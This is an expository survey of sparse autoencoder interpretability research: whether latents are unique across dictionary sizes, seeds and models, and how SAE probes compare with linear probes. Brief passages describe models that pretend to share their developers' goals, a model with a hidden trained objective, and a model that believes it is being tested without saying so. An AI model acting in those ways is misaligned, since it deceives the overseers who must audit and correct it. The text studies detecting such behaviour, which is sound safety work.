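An autoencoder's loss is non-convex, with many separate low points, and the starting weights affect which one training settles in. But even an autoencoder that reached the lowest point could have the wrong features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes, six features in all. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, such as "blue square". If colours and shapes always occur at the same strength, the L1 penalty is lower with latents for the nine combinations than with latents for the six features, as it was with a single latent for legal contracts in the earlier example.

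Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the dictionary of feature directions is unique under certain conditions. Every activation must be exactly a weighted sum of at most $K$ of the dictionary's $M$ directions. Any $2K$ of the directions must be far from linearly dependent, and every combination of $K$ features must occur, with strengths that vary freely. Under these conditions, no other such dictionary can reproduce all the activations with fewer than $K$ directions at a time, and one with fewer than $M$ directions in total will need at least $2K$ of them for some activations. Any such dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ must be identical to the original.

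The nine-latent dictionary escapes this theorem because the strengths in the example are fixed. If blue could occur at strength 1 with square at 0.3, the "blue square" direction would no longer fit. Real features probably break the conditions too, since many of them come in hierarchies. A text about jazz is always about music, so "jazz" never occurs without "music". Let $\mathbf{a}_p$ be the direction of the parent feature, music, and $\mathbf{a}_c$ that of the child, jazz, with strengths $z_p$ and $z_c$. For any positive number $\lambda$,

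$$z_p\,\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\,\mathbf{a}_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,\mathbf{a}_p + z_c\,(\mathbf{a}_c - \lambda\,\mathbf{a}_p).$$

The right-hand side gives the same activation with the same number of active latents, but a different direction for jazz. Peng and colleagues point out that both versions are active on the same texts, so the meaning of each latent can be determined even when its direction can't be.

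### Larger dictionaries

The best-known difference between dictionaries is feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. It split into two latents in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the one of 34 million. If the model has a San Francisco feature, it is hard to say which dictionary contains it.

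Splitting may show a real hierarchy at different resolutions, as Bricken and colleagues suggest. Their 512-latent dictionary has one latent for base64, while their 4,096-latent dictionary has three, one responding mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The difference between letters and digits matters for the model's predictions because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token in base64 is never followed by another digit. The third latent puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They had not been looking for that distinction, so they probably did not read it into the data.

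But the hierarchy is untidy, because Bricken and colleagues report that latents merge as well as split when the dictionary grows. Larger dictionaries also contain latents with no counterpart in smaller ones. Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents for earthquakes in their two larger dictionaries and nothing similar nearby in the smallest. Even the largest had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all. A concept tended to get its own latent only if it appeared more often than about once in $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of working latents.

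Leask and colleagues distinguished splitting from new information with a technique called stitching. They trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. An autoencoder's output is a sum with one term per latent, so a latent from a large dictionary can be added to a small one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the small dictionary lacked, and they call it "novel". If the error rises, the sum includes some information twice, and they call the latent a "reconstruction" latent.

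Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers classed a latent in the larger dictionary as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one. They then added the novel latents one by one, and swapped groups of old latents for their closest counterparts in the larger dictionary. Both steps reduced the error on average, and by repeating them the researchers moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288.

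Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents produced 657 latents with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Where it is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary is evidently missing something, not just describing it more coarsely.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries closely resembled several latents in the smaller ones, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". This is a bigger problem for the idea of true features than incompleteness, which is not a serious objection because the features on a short list can all be true ones.

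### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, and it used about four for each.

Many of the meta-latents are easy to interpret. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained on GPT-2's activations in the usual way. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest directions from such a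 dictionary, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

These results show that many latents in large dictionaries can be described as combinations of simpler ones, but not that GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining those parts. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so its descriptions leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. Bricken and colleagues also suggest another reason why related latents have similar directions, which is that they have similar effects on the next token. A model could use a single variable for Einstein and still place it near its variables for physicists and for Germans, because the same words tend to follow all of them. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models, and no dictionary close in size to those for Sonnet.

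Peng and colleagues make the strongest case on the other side. They argue that a small dictionary should find the most common true features, and that larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary.

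Their theory also predicts that a broad latent lost through splitting will come back once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the broad feature and its special cases. Among the examples they found, the best latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, because more specific latents took over some of the words, and then became more accurate again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, so forcing too much sparsity may cause some of the splitting.

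Small dictionaries do mix features in these experiments. One latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, and the largest dictionary has separate latents for these. This is good evidence that enlarging a dictionary can make its latents more monosemantic, but it is less direct evidence about language models in general. The autoencoders used no L1 penalty, and an embedding model may organise its one vector per text differently from a model that predicts the next token. The threshold of 0.7 also lets directions count as "matching" when they are 45 degrees apart, which is far closer than chance in a space of thousands of dimensions but not identical.

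### Different random seeds

Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, are trained to solve the same problem. Differences between their latents are therefore harder to explain as differences in resolution than those between dictionaries of different sizes, where the problem also changes.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared.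 For autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even when they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A researcher who trains one autoencoder will miss many interpretable latents that another run would have found.

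These autoencoders were a newer type, TopK, which drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more with one another. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents. The paper calls a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% do.

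| Autoencoder | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The figures are not comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who also required the encoder weights to match and used larger dictionaries. But the L1 autoencoders are by far the most consistent in the table, though they reconstruct the model's activations less accurately. The objection from random seeds is therefore much weaker for the kind of autoencoder behind the original claim than the 30% figure suggests.

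Latents can also be consistent across seeds without being correct. If the L1 penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", it does so from every starting point, and a hundred runs could all learn the same wrong nine latents. Differences between seeds are evidence that at least some latents are not the model's units, but we can't conclude that the latents shared across seeds are.

Some of the disagreement comes from too little training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million. With the L1 penalty, the share of latents that matched the reference rose from 28% to 41% to 47%. With BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, it rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. The reconstructions were close to the reference long before the latents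 were, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that another run would find the same latents.

These percentages may even be too high. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights.

More data doesn't remove the problem entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs converge on the same features as the data grow, but their proof assumes that the best solution is unique and that training finds it. Runs can still differ when either assumption fails. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about good design. They reached an average correlation of 0.80 between the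 dictionaries of different TopK runs, and argue that researchers should routinely report such figures.

### Stable subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether the unstable latents matter. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and removed either stable or unstable latents from the reconstruction, taking out four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Labels for the unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

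Their explanation is that the autoencoder finds the right region of activation space but divides it up differently each time. They illustrated this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features each had their own direction, and another 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. A latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, even though the runs found roughly the same plane.

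The evidence that this happens in GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable latents of one run span much the same subspace as those of another, but its effective dimension is roughly 450 to 500, or 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Any two subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

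### Different models

Bricken and colleagues found similar latents in a second one-layer transformer, which had its own dictionary, and took this as evidence that features are real. They matched each latent in the first dictionary to the one in the second whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 41 million tokens. The correlations for their four detailed examples were 0.91 for Arabic script, 0.92 for DNA, 0.85 for base64 and 0.92 for Hebrew.

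The median correlation with the best match was 0.72 across all latents, not just these hand-picked four, compared with 0.46 for neurons. At 0.72, one latent's activity accounts for about half the variance in the other's. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the two dictionaries came from different models and different samples of text, and starting weights alone could not have produced such agreement.

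The match between the two transformers' latents shows that the latents reflect something common to both cases. That could be a feature that both models learned, or a pattern in the text that any model's activations would preserve. The two transformers had the same architecture and training data, which Bricken and colleagues call the most minimal kind of universality one could hope for. Peng and colleagues varied the data instead of the model. When they trained dictionaries on different collections of text, between 26 and 59% of latents matched, compared with a median of 1% for the directions found by PCA.

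### Features that need more than one dimension

Every comparison so far assumes that a feature is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) looked for irreducibly multi-dimensional features, which can't be split into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Using autoencoders, they found the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, along with similar circles for the months. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate, for example, which day comes a certain number of days after another.

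A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a circle, but only out of straight directions. Suppose a concept can lie anywhere on a circle of radius $r$, and the dictionary has $n$ latents spaced evenly around it. A point that lies exactly on one latent's direction needs only that latent, with a penalty of $r$. A point halfway between two latents needs both, and the penalty is

$$\frac{r}{\cos(\pi/n)}.$$

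With four latents this is 41% more than $r$, with eight it is 8% more, and with sixteen it is 2% more. Adding latents always reduces the penalty, so larger dictionaries will tend to split the circle further without ever reaching a final set of features. If all points on the circle are equally common, rotating all the latents by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, so different seeds will give different latents. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that such shapes might explain why features keep splitting, and that the "correct number" of features may not be well defined.

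In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for colours, temperatures and ages as well as days. Autoencoders can describe such a shape with a small group of latents that are always active together, or with many latents that each cover one patch. In practice they mix the two inefficiently. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that different seeds can give different but equally valid descriptions, and that researchers should look for groups of latents instead of interpreting each latent separately.

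It is still unclear how much of a model has this form. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), a study of multi-dimensional structure in Qwen 3.5, reports that much of it is one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. Even the weekday circle is open to question. Activations for weekdays in ordinary text sometimes fall between the seven days. To test whether this is movement around the circle or a shift caused by the preceding words, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) replaces the final weekday of each passage with each of the seven in turn. If the days are seven spokes, as the title suggests, seven ordinary latents would describe them well.

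Allowing for shapes does not guarantee a unique answer either. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tests a method whose units are blocks of several directions, using ten random seeds. Single blocks almost always recovered spheres, helices and a few other shapes, but results for the remaining shapes varied from seed to seed.

### The claim that survives

Bricken and colleagues' most important claim, in their view, is that latents are more monosemantic than neurons. Non-uniqueness does little to weaken this, because the claim is about each latent in a given dictionary and can be true of two dictionaries that have few latents in common. The latent for country names in Supreme Court citations has a clear meaning whether or not another run finds it. However, monosemanticity does depend on the level of detail. A latent for San Francisco has one meaning if we only distinguish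 between cities, but eleven if we use the distinctions in a larger dictionary.

There is fair evidence that many latents reflect some structure in the activations and not just the autoencoder's starting weights, because they recur across seeds and autoencoder sizes. This is especially true of latents that are often active and those trained with an L1 penalty. Experiments on the model's behaviour are needed to determine whether that structure consists of the variables that later layers use.

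The claim that a dictionary lists the model's features does not hold. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to verify, for instance, that a model would never lie by checking every one of its features. That would require a complete list. With the dictionaries available so far, finding no latent for deception might mean only that the dictionary was too small, or that training with another seed would have found one.

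## The case for judging sparse autoencoders by their use

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be useful without giving a complete or unique list of a model's features. Some researchers therefore ask whether its latents help with a task more than simpler tools do, and set aside whether they are the model's own units. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, took this approach in a March 2025 post. They thought it clear that current SAEs do not capture a true set of concepts, and were unsure whether such a set exists. But an approximate account of a model might still be enough to tell, for example, whether the model is only pretending to share its developers' goals.

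They argued that if SAEs will eventually help with problems like that, SAEs should already make something possible that is hard to do without them. They wanted a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability, and well-built alternatives to compare SAEs against. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had a similar motive. Nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so researchers had mostly graded SAEs on stand-ins such as reconstruction error. Both groups chose detection as their task, which means deciding from a model's activations whether a text has some property.

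### Linear probes and sparse probes

The standard tool for detection is a linear probe. Researchers collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, run the model on all of them, and record an activation $\mathbf{x}$ for each. They then fit a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that the following number is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

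A probe is a logistic regression fitted to labelled examples, so it can only detect something that a person has already thought of.

A sparse probe reads a few latents instead of the whole activation. Kantamneni and colleagues first computed each latent's average value on the texts with the property ($T_1$) and on those without it ($T_0$), and took the difference:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in T_1} f_i(\mathbf{x}) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in T_0} f_i(\mathbf{x})\right|$$

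They kept the $k$ latents with the largest differences, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression to those alone.

The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks. A sparse probe on the latents might still do better than a linear probe on the activation when the labelled data are poor. If there are 50 labelled texts and each activation has several thousand numbers, a linear probe has so many weights that it can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many of these perfect probes will depend on something irrelevant and fail on new texts. A probe limited to 16 latents can fit fewer irrelevant patterns, and if one of the latents represents the property, the probe needs little more than that latent.

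### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the probes with five baselines that used the activations directly: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, a nearest-neighbour method, boosted decision trees, and a small neural network.

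Someone who tries many SAEs and reports whichever does best on the test data will find some wins by luck. To prevent this, the researchers simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on a separate validation set, and only then looks at the test set. They ran the simulation with the five baselines alone and again with sparse probes added, and compared the test AUCs. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

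With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner would choose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score would fall slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit with such good data. They had more hope for four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Result for sparse probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
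| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Changed texts | Eight datasets with translated, altered or harder test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison with logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and would have been a poor basis for choosing the best method.

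One task in the fourth row was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The researchers had suspected that sparse probes were failing because they included irrelevant latents. On two tasks, removing the latents that OpenAI's o1 model judged irrelevant raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, but this made up for little of the drop, because the relevant latents themselves did not generalise to the new texts.

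These results conflicted with an earlier Anthropic study, which had found SAE probes slightly ahead. That study had used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they switched to highest values, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But their baseline still used only one token, and when they replaced it with a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the share fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's baseline had also covered the whole text, but it took the highest value of each entry in the activation, which works badly because single entries of the residual stream have no particular meaning.

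Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers worked hard on a baseline. The researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, so they are less likely to have neglected the sparse probes.

The main comparison used JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries, so it could have missed some advantage of the L1 penalty. But Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight designs on Gemma 2 2B, starting with the original ReLU autoencoder of 2023. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

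### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues studied in more depth one task that matters to developers, recognising when a user is asking a chatbot for help in doing harm. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model to comply with something it would normally refuse, to some harmful requests. They also wrapped some requests in instructions that made them harmless, such as asking only how many words the text contains. The out-of-distribution test used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless wrappers, such as asking for synonyms of the key words. There were 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

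A linear probe on the residual stream had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and at least 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 latents fitted the training set and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, that a sparse probe would avoid accidental patterns in the training data and so do better when the data changed.

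The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection, and had learned from ordinary text instead of conversations with the model. Further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation, which uses every active latent, and measured how much worse it did than a probe on the original activation:

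| Autoencoder | Loss on training prompts | Loss on new prompts of the same kind | Loss on out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 means that the probe puts roughly one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, compared with at most about one in 1,000 for the original activations. The reconstruction had lost something that the probe needed, and the limit on the number of latents can't explain this result.

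After these experiments, the DeepMind team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues say the probing results alone would not have been enough to justify this. Other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering models and at removing dangerous knowledge from them, and the known successes mostly involved narrow tasks with simple concepts. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat the alternatives. They kept SAEs as one tool among others but suspected that the field had over-invested in them.

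### What failure at detection implies

A dictionary can fail at detection even if all its latents are monosemantic, because it may have no latents for the concept the annotators had in mind. The "living room" latent seems to have a clear meaning, the English phrase. It failed on French sentences because it was too narrow, which is a failure of sensitivity and not evidence against its specificity.

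Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations of their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would do badly. The latents for the relevant concepts may be muddled. Some of those concepts may be missing from the dictionary. Or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns in the data just as well as the real signal, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to pick out the signal. They guess that several of these are true. Only muddled latents would count directly against monosemanticity, and the experiment doesn't distinguish that explanation from the other three.

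Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, went further in an exchange that followed the post. He expected that sparse probes might not generalise much better than linear ones even if an SAE split activations into readable parts with nothing missing. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues make a similar concession and suggest repeating their study on models trained to play board games, where the true features are known.

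Nanda, a co-author of both the DeepMind post and the study of 113 datasets, replied to Marks that he would have been content with sparse probes that came close. He took the size of the gap to mean that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts or because the SAE was bad at learning it. This is a good argument against relying on the dictionary for this task. But a linear probe learns from the annotators' labels, and the model may use a slightly different concept from theirs. A latent that matched the model's concept exactly would then score lower than the probe. One commenter on the post proposed the fairer test of predicting something the model itself will do, such as refusing a request, before the user has finished writing the request.

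Success at detecting a concept would not prove that a latent is monosemantic either. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task was to identify headlines published while Barack Obama was president. The best latent reached an AUC of 0.78, though its label described strings of numbers, often in mathematical notation.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Detection, steering and the removal of knowledge all require someone to name a concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs do badly at these tasks because there are many other ways to act on a known concept. An SAE's dictionary is a list of concepts to choose from, which a linear probe can't produce. They therefore recommend SAEs for questions whose answer is a concept, such as what makes people click on a headline.

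Their main example is a method that Rajiv Movva, one of the paper's two lead authors, had developed with colleagues. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selects the latents that best predict the number of clicks, and has a language model label each one. A label such as "protests or actions of dissent" then becomes a hypothesis about what attracts readers. The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model directly, sorting the headlines into topics, and counting short phrases. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

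Researchers have used the same procedure on other texts. In data on which chatbot answers people prefer, it showed that people often chose toxic answers and often passed over answers that stressed environmental sustainability. In a comparison of two sizes of the open model OLMo 2, it showed that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Most researchers would not have thought to test either hypothesis.

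An imperfect latent does less harm in finding hypotheses than in detection. Suppose a latent for protests is active on only 60% of the headlines about protests. A detector built on it would miss the other 40%, but a researcher looking for hypotheses only has to read the latent's label. Without using the latent, a language model can then mark every headline about a protest, and the researcher can check whether those headlines get more clicks. The label has to suggest something true, but the latent doesn't have to be one of the model's own units or respond to every example of its concept.

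Peng, Movva and colleagues also cite a study of how a Claude model writes rhyming verse, which used close relatives of SAEs. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further interventions supported this. In this case the discovery depended on the latent's specificity, because a latent for animals in general would not have indicated whether the model had planned the rhyme.

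### Whether simpler tools can discover the same things

The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains many of the results, but simpler tools now also match sparse autoencoders on some discovery tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for full stops and other punctuation could tell ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82. This was due to a flaw in the dataset, in which the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When the researchers applied an ordinary logistic regression probe to 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation, so it would have revealed the same flaw.

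Another latent, for ungrammatical text, revealed errors in CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences that people have labelled as acceptable or not. Many of the sentences on which the latent and the labels disagreed were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models put the share of wrong labels at 25% in a sample of 1,000 sentences. Logistic regression also revealed errors of this kind. It was about as accurate as the latent across all the corrected labels, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, probably because its direction was learned without labels and so could not reflect their mistakes.

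In both cases the researchers found the problem with an SAE first and the simpler route afterwards, when they knew what they were looking for. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind had a similar experience. In an early version of their harmful-intent data, only the harmless prompts included questions. They noticed because one of the best latents for separating the two groups responded to question marks, and they doubt that they would have noticed with linear probes alone unless they had read through the data. They corrected the data before comparing the methods, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates the SAE's contribution.

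The best-known test of SAEs for discovery is an auditing exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which teams searched a model for an objective its trainers had hidden. SAEs at first seemed to be the best technique for part of this work. But Marks, who worked on the exercise, reports that semantic search, which looks up passages by meaning, was a good alternative. He concludes that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. The exercise is therefore much stronger evidence that an SAE can help an investigator find something unexpected than that the investigator needed one. But semantic search requires access to the training data, which outside auditors may not have.

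Marks himself attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding the unexpected. He sees more value in controlling a known concept without labelled examples of it, a use that fits neither side of the division. He and his colleagues had worked with a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. They could identify the gender latents from their labels and remove them, without data that separated gender from profession. A simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, later turned out to work well too. Marks took this to mean that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still expects the latent-based approach to matter where no such shortcut exists. In the same discussion, another participant doubted that such cases would arise often, since developers could usually make the effort to create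 the missing data.

### Priorities and open dictionaries in late 2026

The two laboratories that did most to develop SAEs have since moved towards judging interpretability by its uses. In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on them directly.

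Anthropic followed a year later. Its team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the need for partial answers has grown because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down and developers have to investigate real incidents of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey reports better progress with tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic already uses them in monitoring but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

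One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). It still compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but replaces the latents with a written description. One copy of the language model learns to describe the activation in words, and a second learns to reconstruct it from the description alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. On a benchmark that requires finding out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without access to the training data.

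The new method removes the work of interpreting each latent, a drawback of tools such as SAEs, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says "don't speak for themselves". Its descriptions may still be unfaithful, because training rewards a description for allowing an accurate reconstruction and does not directly require it to be true. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

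SAEs remain in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 included work on SAEs trained on averages over a whole turn of conversation. Outside the laboratories, much of the research depends on dictionaries that companies release publicly, such as Gemma Scope 2 for Google's Gemma 3 models and Qwen-Scope for Alibaba's Qwen models. The dictionaries that these studies take from Gemma Scope 2 are JumpReLU autoencoders and those from Qwen-Scope are TopK, so none uses the plain L1 design.

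In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to train language models to label a latent from its decoder direction alone, without examples of text that activates it. The new labels agreed with the existing ones for about half of a broad sample of latents in an early layer of the largest Gemma 3 model, but for only about one in 20 in a late layer of the smallest. A researcher can therefore use a released dictionary instead of training one, but still has to do part of the work of interpreting it.

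Even recent dictionaries can lack a direction that simple methods find. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied what determines the language Gemma 3 4B writes in. They computed the difference between the model's average activations on prompts for translation into English and on prompts for translation into other languages. Adding this single vector at layer 16 switched most of the outputs to English. No set of latents from Gemma Scope 2 reproduced the effect. A later distinction between related languages did show up clearly in the latents, but changing the activation at that position did not change the output language.

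## Does a readable latent show that a real feature was found?

Nobody can read millions of latents by hand, so the claim that most of them are readable depends on automated interpretability scores. A high score shows that a latent's label predicts where the latent is active. If it also showed that the autoencoder had found something the language model learned, scores should drop when there is no learned feature to find. Researchers have tested this by randomising the language model and by randomising parts of the autoencoder, and scores stayed surprisingly high in both cases.

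### How the score is computed

Predicting a latent's activity token by token, as Cunningham and colleagues did, is expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline with five cheaper methods. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a version of it with four steps:

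1. They choose 200 latents at random, leaving out any that are almost never active.
2. For each latent, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly and writes a short label.
3. They collect 100 other passages, 50 that activate the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that do not.
4. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini, which sees the label but not the activations, judges whether each passage activates the latent.

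The score is the share of correct judgements. Because half the passages are active and half are not,

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{judged active} \mid \text{active}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{judged inactive} \mid \text{inactive}),$$

and guessing gives 0.5. A variant called fuzzing marks particular tokens in each passage and asks whether the latent is active on those tokens, which also tests whether the label identifies the right words.

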